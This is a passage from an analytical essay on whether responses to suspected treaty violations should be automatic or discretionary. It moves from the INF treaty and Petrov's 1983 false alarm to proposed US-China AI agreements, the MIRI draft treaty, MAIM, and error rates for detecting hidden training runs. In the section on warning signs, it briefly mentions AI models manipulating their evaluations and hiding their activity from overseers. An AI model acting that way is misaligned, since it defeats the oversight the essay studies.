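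In 2017 an American official confirmed that Russia had begun deploying the missile. The United States responded that December by starting research on a similar missile, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*. President Trump announced in October 2018 that he would end the treaty. In December his administration declared Russia in "material breach" and gave it 60 days to comply, but Russia did not. The United States gave notice of withdrawal on 2 February 2019, and the treaty ended on 2 August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019).

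The American government therefore took five years to go from accusing Russia to withdrawing from the treaty. The delay gave Russia time to return to compliance, but Russia used it to finish testing the missile and deploy it. But the evidence became easier for allies to accept during that time, and in December 2018 NATO's foreign ministers jointly said that Russia had broken the treaty.

It is doubtful that withdrawing from the INF Treaty punished Russia. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty* (2019) reports that two Democratic members of Congress, Adam Smith and Jim Cooper, objected that it gave Russia a "free pass for violating" the treaty. In Green and Porter's cartel, a return to open competition deters cheating because every firm prefers cooperation. But Russia may have preferred to be free of the treaty. Trump also wanted to be able to match China,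 which had never signed it. Deciding on a penalty in advance might have helped, mainly by forcing the United States to think of one that Russia would mind.

Officials made the 2014 finding against Russia five years before they were ready to leave the treaty. They may have found it easier to accuse Russia because the finding triggered no automatic penalty and did not commit them to anything. The case may also help explain why officials delay findings that do trigger mandatory penalties.

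### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

Governments cannot wait when missiles seem to be in the air. In the early hours of 26 September 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov was running a satellite warning centre outside Moscow when its computer reported an American missile launch, and then four more. Tensions were already high. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) explains that the United States was about to deploy new missiles in Europe. An officer who knew this might well have found an attack plausible.

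Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and he noticed that ground-based radar showed nothing. Russia Matters reports that investigators traced the error to a satellite that had registered sunlight reflected off clouds as missile launches.

People disagree about how close this came to war. The nuclear weapons expert Bruce Blair, quoted in Futility Closet's *Close Call* (2009), called it "the closest we've come to accidental nuclear war." Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, thinks Petrov did the right thing but did not avert a war. He explains on his website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022), that the Soviet Union planned to retaliate only after nuclear weapons had exploded on its territory, not to launch on a warning.

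According to Podvig, the computer also sent the alarm up the chain of command automatically, so Petrov could not have kept it to himself. At least three more command centres would have assessed it. If they had all believed it, the General Staff would at most have issued a preliminary command, which readied forces to retaliate but did not launch anything.

Podvig's account is more convincing because it describes the actual Soviet procedure, while the popular version assumes the Soviet Union worked like the United States. There was still some danger, because Podvig accepts that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the attack, and American intelligence might have noticed Soviet forces preparing to fire.

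Petrov correctly judged that the computer's warning was false, but a well-designed rule could also have caught the error. If the system had required both satellites and radar to detect an attack before raising the alarm, it would not have raised one that night. A rule that accepted the satellite signal alone would have passed the error on. The episode is therefore a better argument for independent sources of evidence than for discretion. Another officer might have decided differently with the same information, but a requirement for radar confirmation would have worked whoever was on duty.

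### Precise and vague red lines

A red line can be vague about the forbidden act or about the consequence, and Obama's was vague about both. According to most of the research, vagueness about the act does more harm.

Altman (2015), in *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, argues that states often try to gain something without openly crossing an opponent's line. They look for lines that are imprecise, that the other side cannot verify, that leave some route open, or that are drawn at an arbitrary point where a small step across seems hardly worth a war. Altman collected data on every case since 1918 in which a state seized territory as a fait accompli. Two-thirds involved a grey area, either an island lying awkwardly between two countries or a stretch of unclear border.

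That suggests states exploit unclear lines. To confirm this, we would also need to know how many areas with unclear borders nobody seized, and whether states draw clear borders mostly in places they care about more.

Altman and the political scientist Nicholas Miller later applied the theory to nuclear programmes. A ban on building a bomb is hard to verify, because a state can assemble one in an ordinary building. Such a ban can also be imprecise. Israel promised not to be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons to the Middle East, and in 1968 its ambassador told American officials that a bomb it had neither tested nor announced would not count as introduced. India called its 1974 test a peaceful explosion. A ban on the plants that make bomb material takes effect earlier and is often easier to check, but if it covers only plutonium, a state can enrich uranium instead. These case histories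 show how states get around a ban, but not how often a better one would have stopped them.

Syria's first attacks fit the same pattern. If the line was "a whole bunch" of chemical weapons, small attacks that were hard to verify might not cross it. We don't know whether Syrian commanders reasoned this way.

Data on economic sanctions support the same conclusion. Clifton Morgan, Navin Bapat and Valentin Krustev compiled records of sanctions threats from 1971 to 2000. The threatening state made a specific demand in 74% of the threats, and these succeeded more often than the rest. Only 47% of the threats were specific about the penalty. But governments may state their demands clearly when they are asking for something small, which would make clear demands look more effective than they are.

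Vagueness about the penalty may have advantages. Altman examined eleven red lines from the Cuban Missile Crisis and found that leaders often combined a clear demand with an unclear consequence. He also found that a state that had just crossed a line feared retaliation for a short time, even if none came. During that time, the other side could offer not to retaliate in exchange for concessions. The Syrian deal, 24 days after Ghouta, looks like such an exchange.

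Sagan (2000) warned that even a vague threat can trap the leader who makes it into carrying it out. The United States had hinted that it might answer a chemical or biological attack with nuclear weapons. If someone attacked anyway, he argued, the president would feel compelled to use nuclear weapons to protect the country's reputation.

Researchers in Prague tested part of this argument by having 1,001 Americans read about a fictional crisis. In the scenario, a president learns that North Korea is planning a chemical attack and either makes no threat, promises an "overwhelming and devastating" response, or explicitly threatens a nuclear strike. North Korea then kills 1,400 Japanese civilians and 650 American troops.

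When the president responded without nuclear weapons, participants approved about as much after the vague threat as after no threat, but clearly less after the explicit one. After a vague threat, they also preferred a president who did not use nuclear weapons to one who did. So the public did not create the trap that Sagan described, although a president might still believe it exists.

In a follow-up, participants thought nuclear use was only slightly more likely after the explicit threat than after the vague one, and the difference was not statistically clear. The vague threat seemed to give the president more freedom with little loss of credibility. By contrast, British participants in Schwartz and Horowitz's research found explicit nuclear threats more believable than a vaguer one. Neither study surveyed the government that the threat was meant to deter.

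Clear lines can also distract. Lebovic (2016) argues in *Red Lines and Green Lights* that early efforts to prevent an Iranian bomb focused too much on where to draw the line and too little on what Iran wanted. Vague promises have a worse reputation because many people blame Britain's unclear commitment to France and Russia for the outbreak of war in 1914. Benson starts with that case in *Constructing International Security* and asks why governments make such promises. One reason is that a firm guarantee can encourage an ally to take risks.

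In *Untied Hands*, the political scientist Dan Reiter (2025) argues that governments avoid binding themselves much more than Schelling supposed, because they would rather make a less credible threat than be dragged into the wrong war. In the opening chapter, "Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility", he lists the usual examples of commitment, including alliance treaties and the small garrison in West Berlin, and disputes that they removed the choice. According to a notice from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, it is also hard to find clear cases of leaders whose own public punished them for backing down. If this is right, there are few binding military threats to study, and the comparison between rules and discretion rests mainly on sanctions.

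The historical record is also biased. A state that challenges a very credible threat has probably already considered the threat and decided to go ahead. Fearon (2002) shows that threats made after such a challenge tend to fail in the cases where they are most credible. Counting which red lines failed in past crises can therefore make precise, believable ones look less effective than they are.

### Delay and error compared with mandatory penalties

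The Salisbury poisoning offers the closest comparison because the United States responded both at its own discretion and under a law that mandated sanctions. It expelled Russian officials months before it made the finding that triggered those sanctions. A government that wants to respond can act quickly without a law requiring it to. The law mattered later, when the administration might otherwise have done nothing more.

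The delays were similar elsewhere. The United States took five years to leave the INF treaty after accusing Russia of violating it, and the European governments waited about six years before starting snapback against Iran. In both cases, governments hoped to save an agreement that punishment would end. Snapback's automatic penalty did not remove that reason for waiting, because a government still had to trigger it.

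Mandatory and discretionary responses differed more in their errors. None of the mandatory penalties clearly hit an innocent government, whereas the discretionary invasion of Iraq punished a country for weapons it did not have. But the mandatory laws imposed only sanctions, which Congress or the president could later lift. Part of the difference therefore comes from comparing sanctions with war, and four discretionary cases are too few to show how much comes from discretion itself.

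The invasion of Iraq shows that keeping the decision open does not guarantee caution. Several Council members believed that Resolution 1441 protected Iraq from punishment until the Council had weighed the inspectors' evidence. Such a rule could have prevented the error if it had bound the United States, but before the inspections began, the United States had reserved its right to act alone.

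## What proposed AI agreements say about suspected violations

No AI agreement between states currently requires its members to punish a violator. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI legally binds the states that ratify it, but relies on reports and consultations instead of penalties. The United States and China, which have the most advanced AI industries, have agreed only to discuss risks and to warn each other about incidents. The choice between binding retaliation rules and case-by-case judgment arises only in proposed agreements.

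### What the United States and China have agreed

In 2024 the United States and China agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons (Lonergan, 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). President Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026 ended without a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). But the two governments set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which match closely except that the White House writes "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI.

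Lonergan notes that these arrangements include no means of verification or enforcement. She treats them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and reduce the risk of accidental escalation. The channel could still help when one side suspects the other. If American monitors noticed an unexplained training run in China, for example, officials could ask about it before deciding anything. The answer might be false, but if the lie were discovered later, it would also be evidence.

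Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Before the meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that at the meeting Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control.

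On 20 November, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The claim rests on his account, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The scope is unclear because he said that humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but also that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", which might allow a small automated cyberattack. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

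If both governments keep to it, the understanding would rule out a machine that launches a major attack by itself, like the imagined Russian system in Schwartz and Horowitz's surveys. It would not rule out automatic sanctions. Nor would it rule out a strict retaliation rule, because an officer who must follow the rule is still a human involved in the decision.

The penalty in the chip example, a halt in chip sales, would take less from China than from a country that still buys freely. Bessent said in his interview that the most advanced chip China could buy under licence was Nvidia's second-tier H200, and that Chinese buyers had ordered few of them. Four days earlier, the Commerce Department had moved to tighten China's access further, including to chips in overseas data centres. Pakistan similarly had less to lose in 1998, because it had already lost much of its American aid.

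### A draft treaty that permits force

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. Its researchers believe that superintelligence, which they define as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, would probably kill everyone if built with present methods. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. They acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will to sign it.

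MIRI's draft agreement would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, used about four times that many. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring. Anyone who owns more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips provide, a set that cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, would have to move their chips into monitored facilities. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would govern by unanimous consensus, according to MIRI's *Summary*. A technical body would monitor compliance.

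If one member suspected another, the procedure would run as follows:

1. The member notifies the suspect and the Council. The suspect must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and explain itself within five days.
2. If the explanation does not settle the matter, the member can ask the Council for a challenge inspection, meaning a short-notice visit to a suspected site. Once the Council approves, the host country must let inspectors in within 24 hours.
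3. If the Council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring or the surrender of chips, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions".

Article XII applies when there is "credible evidence" that a state or anyone else is working towards superintelligence in violation of the agreement, or is about to start. A member then "may undertake Protective Actions that are necessary and proportionate", and does not need the Council's recommendation to do so. Protective Actions include cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military attacks on data centres.

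The word "may" means that no member has to act on credible evidence, and Article XII sets no penalty for not acting. A member should first try other measures, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council, except in emergencies and "time-sensitive situations". That exception could cover many cases. Ten thousand H100s running at half their top speed would pass the legal limit in a little over two days, before the suspect's five-day deadline to explain itself. Scher and colleagues concede that this deadline may need to be shorter, although it is already half the ten days that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows.

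A member that takes Protective Actions must publish its purpose, its targets and what would make it stop. The other members agree not to retaliate against measured actions that meet the article's requirements. This promise addresses the counter-retaliation that Baliga and colleagues' model leaves out, but a country that had just lost a legal data centre to a mistaken strike might not feel bound by it.

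Similar agreements often leave the threat implicit, but Scher and colleagues wrote it down because they consider deterrence essential to the agreement and think that being clear about the incentives will make it work better. Spelling out when members may act also lets the drafters limit abuse. The draft makes the threat clear, as Schelling advised, but does not follow his further advice to make it hard to abandon.

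They may not need the second part. A government that believed a violation could kill everyone would have little need for a rule requiring it to act. The weapons in Article XII can also stop a training run before it finishes, so a defender would still have a reason to use them after deterrence failed. In the opening chip example, by contrast, the ministers met after the forbidden model existed.

A government with much to gain from stopping a guilty suspect will accept weaker evidence, so it is more likely to act too soon. Article XII does not specify how strong credible evidence must be, so one government could demand an inspector's report while another accepted a satellite image and an electricity bill.

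### What counts as evidence of an aim

Article XII also requires evidence that the suspect's activities are "aimed at" superintelligence. Monitors cannot measure this aim the way they can measure electricity use or count chips.

*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version of the text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says in its definitions that unauthorised AI development that breaks the training limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". This applies Schelling's idea of punishing a visible act instead of the real offence, and it has the same drawback of catching those who committed only the visible act. For example, a company that trained an oversized medical model without permission would count as trying to build superintelligence.

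Scher and colleagues cite a precedent that shows how easily non-compliance can be mistaken for evidence of weapons. Operation Desert Fox, the 1998 bombing campaign, followed Iraq's failure to comply with UN weapons inspectors. That failure was poor evidence that Iraq had weapons, since it had already destroyed its chemical stockpile.

### Harder to inspect than to attack

Under the draft, a challenge inspection would need the consent of the whole Executive Council. While China and the United States are the only two members, each could block an inspection of a data centre on its own territory. Attacking the same data centre would require less agreement, because either country could decide alone that it had credible evidence and act on it.

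The proposed agreement partly compensates for this. The United States and China would each verify compliance independently, with full access to the technical body's data, and would promise not to interfere with each other's satellites and other remote monitoring. Whistleblowers would get legal protection and asylum. Still, remote evidence may not be enough to tell a forbidden training run from a weather simulation, and an inspection is the easiest way to protect an innocent suspect.

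In the version on the book's website, a 15-seat council could approve an inspection by majority vote, so no single country could block it. Article XII of that version has the same "credible evidence" test and "may" wording. The change to a two-member council that decides by consensus probably makes the agreement easier for Washington and Beijing to accept. Scher and colleagues write that decision-making power should reflect "underlying geopolitical realities".

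The consensus requirement also makes errors harder to correct. The Council would review every Protective Action, and if it found one unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it could respond as it would to any other violation. But if the United States had made the mistake, the Council would need an American vote to make that finding. Article XII provides no compensation for the victim of a mistaken attack.

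### The parts of the draft that bind

The draft's mandatory responses are part of its monitoring system. If inspectors cannot verify what the chips in a monitored facility are doing, the facility must shut down, even if nobody has established that anyone broke the rules. This gives the owner a strong reason to make verification easy. A mistaken shutdown leaves some chips idle, which is expensive but reversible.

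A legal training run above 10²² operations needs approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, so it cannot begin if either side does not respond. The technical body can also pause a run if it finds the monitoring data alarming, but it is not required to.

Scher and colleagues mention stronger measures that they chose not to include. Manufacturers could build chips that stop working unless several countries regularly approve their licences. If a country left the agreement, the others would stop approving its licences. Like snapback, this would make the penalty the default, and it would not rely on customs officers or banks to enforce it. Alternatively, a pair of kill switches could let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chip clusters. Each country would still have to decide whether to use its switch, and it could not undo a mistake.

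The rules on withdrawal are closer to a binding penalty. A member must give 12 months' notice and cooperate in removing or disabling its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment. It remains subject to Protective Actions after it leaves. The end of the INF Treaty, by contrast, left Russia free to deploy the missiles it had been building. But a country determined to leave could refuse to cooperate. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its nuclear programme despite UN sanctions.

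### Inspections that nobody has to request

*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, was published in June 2026 by the Alva Myrdal Centre, an arms control research centre at Uppsala University. They studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015, and recommend a new international inspectorate that would continuously monitor electricity grids, chip exports and cloud computing use. An anomaly in computing activity would automatically trigger an inspection, a step that the MIRI draft leaves to a unanimous vote.

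Their argument for this is more about politics than speed. Under most treaties, a state has to accuse another before a challenge inspection can happen. They argue that states have historically failed to do so when a great power backs the violator, so verification "cannot depend on a state being willing to accuse". The record of the Chemical Weapons Convention supports this argument. Its members have been able to demand challenge inspections since 1997, but none did in the first 25 years. Other explanations are possible, since members could also raise concerns in milder ways.

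Automatic inspections would not shorten every delay. In the Iranian case, inspectors had been reporting violations for about six years before the European governments triggered snapback. But because the automatic response is only an inspection, a false alarm would not directly punish anyone, though the host country would lose some time and perhaps some commercial or military secrets.

The MIRI draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country, and an automatic trigger could use them up quickly if ordinary computing often looked suspicious. Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave the calibration of the triggers and the rules on access to future work. The access rules matter just as much, because a country that could turn inspectors away would regain the discretion that the trigger had removed.

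They also name three ways in which AI differs from the weapons that earlier inspectors dealt with. Sarin has no civilian use, whereas the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous instead of testing for a substance. People with the skills to make that judgment may earn $500,000 to $3 million a year in industry, compared with $80,000 to $130,000 for an inspector at the international nuclear or chemical weapons agencies. AI capabilities change on a cycle of 6 to 24 months, so the inspection procedures would need constant revision. Each revision could be used to weaken a binding rule.

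### Warning signs that trigger a slowdown

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes that the two countries agree in advance to slow or pause specified development steps when certain warning signs appear. Wagman, who used to lead Israel's authority against money laundering and terrorist financing, argues that waiting until a model can copy itself or evade human control may be too late.

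Her list of possible signs includes rapid growth in the share of AI research that AI does by itself and models' increasingly sophisticated attempts to manipulate their evaluations. It also includes sharp progress towards dangerous biological or cyber capabilities, unusual increases in computing power, and practices that hide from the people in charge what autonomous systems are doing.

A slowdown can begin without anyone being guilty and is not a punishment, so it avoids the hardest part of attribution. It would also be easier to reverse than an attack on a data centre, although a company that paused for three months because of a false alarm could not recover the lost time.

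Words such as "rapid" and "unusual" are open to dispute, however. Days before Wagman's article was published, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had cited accelerating AI-assisted research as a reason to slow down, so the first warning sign had arguably already appeared. Negotiators would have to replace these words with numerical thresholds, and each country would want thresholds that its own companies had not yet reached.

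Several of the signs are also visible only from inside a company. A laboratory that expected to pause if its tests found attempts to manipulate evaluations would have a reason to test less, much as American officials had a reason not to learn too much about Pakistan's bomb. Wagman suggests that independent evaluators working inside companies, an idea of Amodei's, could supply part of the evidence, but adds that they would not show one government what was happening in the other's laboratories. She considers perfect verification impossible and wants cheating to be detectable and damaging enough to the cheater that complying makes strategic sense.

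*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) discusses how governments could turn their goals into claims that can be checked. For example, the goal "no dangerous training" could become the claim "this data centre ran no job above 10²⁴ operations last month". The report, published by the Safe AI Forum, a non-profit that organises international dialogues on AI safety, covers three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. These vary in maturity, and finding arrangements that the US and China would both accept will take more research and testing.

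A rule that triggers retaliation can be no more reliable than the claim that a violation occurred. Governments that wanted a binding rule soon would have to tie it to something they can already check, even if that is only loosely connected to what they fear.

### Sabotage without an agreement

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described a threat that needs no treaty. If one state makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project. They might begin with covert cyberattacks and bomb the data centres if those fail. The three called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They argued that the great powers are already in this position because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage.

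Under MAIM, each state relies on its own intelligence and decides for itself when to act, and no institution reviews the decision. To reduce mistakes, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed that governments make clear how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and help rivals distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services, through inspections if necessary.

David Abecassis, who later helped write the MIRI draft, argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the red line was too unclear for deterrence to work. One candidate is the point where AI systems improve themselves with little human involvement. But companies hand over research to AI gradually, so two governments could easily disagree about whether a project had reached that point. A state that doesn't know where the line is may cross it by accident, or stop well short of it and feel cheated when a rival goes further.

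In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold objected that states may be unable to observe each other's progress reliably. Chips and data centres are an imperfect guide, because a better algorithm can achieve the same result with less hardware. A government could therefore miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one.

Covert sabotage that passes for a technical fault, as Stuxnet did at first, may delay a project, but the victim learns nothing from it about where the red line is. Large training runs also sometimes fail for ordinary reasons, and under MAIM a government might suspect a rival each time.

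The MIRI draft addresses some of these criticisms by setting numerical limits and creating a monitoring system. It keeps MAIM's central feature, that each state decides for itself when to attack.

### AI agents as a commitment device

*Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes instead to build compliance into AI agents, which are systems that carry out complicated tasks on their own. Such an agent would follow its government's instructions loyally but refuse any action that violated a particular treaty. The treaty's text would be the reference for what the agent may do.

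Suppose two governments agreed not to attack each other's power grids and each used treaty-following agents for its cyber operations. If an official ordered an attack on the other country's grid, the agents would refuse. The article describes this as a "self-executing" commitment, because the state would not have to keep deciding to honor it. It could also reduce the need for intrusive monitoring and make it harder for agents to exploit loopholes.

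This arrangement mainly binds the suspect. If it worked, there would be fewer violations to detect or punish. But the article also envisages treaties that compel agents to act, and names alliance guarantees as a possible future use. A defender could apply the same idea to sanctions. An agent that processed export licences could refuse every application from a country after an agreed trigger, whatever the current minister wanted. Giving an agent similar control over weapons would conflict with the understanding that Bessent described.

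The device has several weak points. A government could switch to an agent without the restriction, so its rivals would need to verify which system was running. The article excludes agents that private companies deploy, although private companies build the most advanced systems in the United States. An agent would also have to interpret the treaty, either under the ordinary international rules or with help from a special tribunal.

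None of this solves the problem of attribution. An agent that imposes sanctions has to know what somebody else did, while one that refuses to attack a power grid only has to understand its own action. The agent imposing sanctions would face the same false alarms as a human official.

The two sides also disagree about whether such agents are possible. The article makes its proposal conditional on technical and legal feasibility, and cites AI systems' growing ability to reason about law. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can be certain why an AI system made a particular choice or how it would behave in an unfamiliar situation. If they are right, a government could not credibly promise that its agent would honour a treaty in a crisis.

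### Which steps the proposals automate

The proposals differ most in which step they take out of human hands.

| Proposed response | Evidence needed | Who decides | Required or permitted | How errors are corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protective Actions in the MIRI draft | "Credible evidence" of work towards superintelligence | Any member | Permitted | Council review afterwards |
| Closing a facility in the MIRI draft | Inspectors cannot verify how its chips are used | Technical body | Required | Presumably by reopening it after verification |
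| Automatic inspection | Anomaly in computing activity | A trigger set in advance | Required | By the inspection itself |
| Agreed slowdown | Warning signs chosen in advance | Depends on how precise the signs are | Required | Presumably by resuming work |
| Sabotage under MAIM | Each state's own intelligence | Each state | Left to each state | No formal procedure |
| Refusal by a treaty-following agent | The agent's reading of the treaty | The agent | Required | Possibly by a tribunal |

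Every required response in the table is a check, a pause or a refusal. The proposals let governments decide whether to attack. This is roughly the right division for limiting the harm from wrongful retaliation, since an unnecessary inspection does far less damage than an unnecessary air strike.

In Article XII, Scher and colleagues justify their caution by citing the "harms and escalatory nature" of Protective Actions, and they forbid members to use these actions as a pretext for seizing territory or changing a government. They hope the short deadlines will persuade members to wait for a ruling before acting, but they accept that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it considers necessary for its security. Rules that require restraint can therefore be as hard to make binding as rules that require retaliation.

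The arguments for automatic steps, from Andersson Sundén and colleagues and from Wagman, are that governments avoid accusing powerful states and tend to act too late. Both arguments apply to sanctions as well as to inspections and slowdowns. Even if an automatic inspection proved that a country had broken the limit, its trading partners could still do nothing. But they would find it harder to claim that the evidence was unclear, which was the easiest excuse under the American sanctions laws.

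An automatic economic penalty would fill the gap between a compulsory inspection and an optional attack. The MIRI draft lets the Council call for sanctions after it finds a violation, but either of the two countries most able to build superintelligence could prevent sanctions against itself by vetoing the finding. Under snapback, by contrast, one accuser's veto was enough to restore sanctions.

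## An automatic trigger for suspected AI violations, worked through with numbers

Researchers have begun to measure how well an outside monitor can recognise a forbidden AI training run, and the error rates look low. But when a monitor checks many sites for a rare violation, most of its alarms will still be false, which limits which responses governments can safely automate.

### Signals from electricity use

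In a large training run, thousands of chips compute in step, which takes a lot of power, then exchange results, which takes less. The cycle repeats about once a second. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, power use across the data centre jumped by tens of megawatts at a time, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Power use is usually less regular during inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests.

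An inspector can look for this pattern close to the chip. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia chip and distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used a similar probe to record a chip's permitted work, then flagged anything that looked different. This caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds.

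Chips also report their temperature, power use and activity. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, trained a program to recognise ML training from nine such readings. The method needs no extra equipment, but Gargiulo and Kulp point out that the operator's software passes on the readings, so a cheating operator could fake them or replay old ones from a permitted job.

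A power meter on a whole building is easier to install and guard than a probe on every chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested this approach on simulated data, using a program that tracks training's rhythm in power use as it speeds up and slows down. They warn that other activities can produce the same rhythm, including bulk testing of a finished model and a regular stream of requests. A chip's own power controls can also produce it.

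None of these methods helps with an undeclared site. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, therefore looked for hidden clusters in electricity grid data. A cluster of 16 H100 chips, about the largest that the MIRI draft would leave unregistered, uses as much electricity as 20 American homes, day and night. It stands out if it has its own meter, but an operator could hide it by putting it on the meter of a business that uses at least five times as much electricity.

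| Study | What it measures | Violations caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimpson | Current into one chip | 188 of 188 hidden episodes | One in 8.8 hours |
| Rahman and Tajdari | The chip's own readings | 98.9% of training runs, but 43% for the hardest disguise | 3.1% of other runs |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Power use of a simulated data centre | At least 96% when the operator does not hide | 1% of five-minute periods |
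| Parshall | Monthly electricity use at 804 real meters | 74–83% of simulated clusters at small and medium-sized businesses | 17 of 804 meters |

Parshall's figures come from an appendix that Parshall says AI wrote. They describe a very simple test that flags any meter whose monthly use rises by 20% and stays up for six months. The appendix also reports tests of detectors that look for the training rhythm on power lines. With one false alarm a day on each of the 200,000 local lines in the United States, these detectors would raise about six million false alarms a month.

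### Signals with no measured error rates

Scher and colleagues would combine power monitoring with chip tracking, inspections, intelligence and whistleblower reports. There seem to be no published error rates for using these other signals to look for forbidden training.

Chip inventories can show that chips are missing, but not what anyone is doing with them. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that researchers can tell which company owns 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced, and that about a million would still be unaccounted for with better records. Some of those could be in a secret data centre, while others may have broken or changed hands without proper paperwork.

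Network traffic could reveal sites that exchange training results, but ordinary backups and cloud services also move large amounts of data. A security engineer interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) described years of trying to flag unusual computer activity automatically and said "we never really succeeded at that." The closest figure to an error rate comes from China's campaign against cryptocurrency mining. According to Parshall, officials in Jiangsu province traced mining traffic to 4,502 internet addresses, and about 21% belonged to public bodies, universities or companies whose machines had been hijacked. A rule that punished the owner of each address would have punished the wrong party in about a fifth of cases.

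Inspectors can miss a well-hidden site, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) gives underwater data centres as an example. They can also mistake legal work for training. A whistleblower may misunderstand a secret but legal project, or may work for a rival. But a project that needs many people is hard to keep secret. Parshall estimates that a training run spread over 130 small sites would need one or two full-time technicians just for repairs, and electricians and building staff might notice the equipment.

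Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that every verification tool is imperfect and that states will often need to combine several. They judge that states could not yet verify rules about computation in data centres, but probably could after five years of serious effort.

### Why most alarms would be false

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. An agreement covers 200 sites, and a monitor checks each one every month. Each check of an innocent site has a 1% chance of a false alarm. One real violation occurs every two years, and the monitor has an 80% chance of detecting it.

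The monitor makes 2,400 checks a year, so it raises 24 false alarms. It also raises an average of 0.4 true alarms a year, because it catches 80% of violations and there is one violation every two years on average. When an alarm sounds, the chance that the site is guilty is therefore only about 1.6%.

When Rahman and Tajdari's program labelled a run as training, it was right 97% of the time, partly because training made up 62% of the runs in their data. If the same program checked 200 sites a month, and only one violation occurred among them every two years, it would raise about 73 false alarms a year, and fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct.

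A false-alarm rate also means little without a time period. Kimpson and colleagues' 1% applies to each five-minute period. If 200 sites each had such a meter and every signal counted as an alarm, inspectors would face 576 false alarms a day.

### Adding an inspection

Suppose every alarm automatically leads to an inspection. Inspectors recognise a real violation 90% of the time and wrongly report one at 2% of innocent sites. On average, the 24 false alarms a year then lead to 0.48 false findings, and the 0.4 true alarms lead to 0.36 correct ones. About 43% of findings are therefore correct.

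The inspection makes the evidence much stronger, but more than half of findings are still wrong. The table shows what happens when one or two assumptions change.

| Assumption | False findings a year | True findings a year | Chance that a finding is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.48 | 0.36 | 43% |
| One violation every ten years | 0.48 | 0.07 | 13% |
| Some legal work fools both stages | 1.63 | 0.36 | 18% |
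| Both of these changes | 1.63 | 0.07 | 4% |
| Monitor has a 0.1% false-alarm rate | 0.05 | 0.36 | 88% |

The third row assumes that one false alarm in ten comes from legal work that also looks like training to an inspector, such as a weather simulation that keeps chips working in step, and that inspectors misjudge half of these cases. This small overlap more than triples the number of false findings. If everything that fooled the monitor also fooled the inspectors, there would be 24 false findings a year and the inspections would add nothing.

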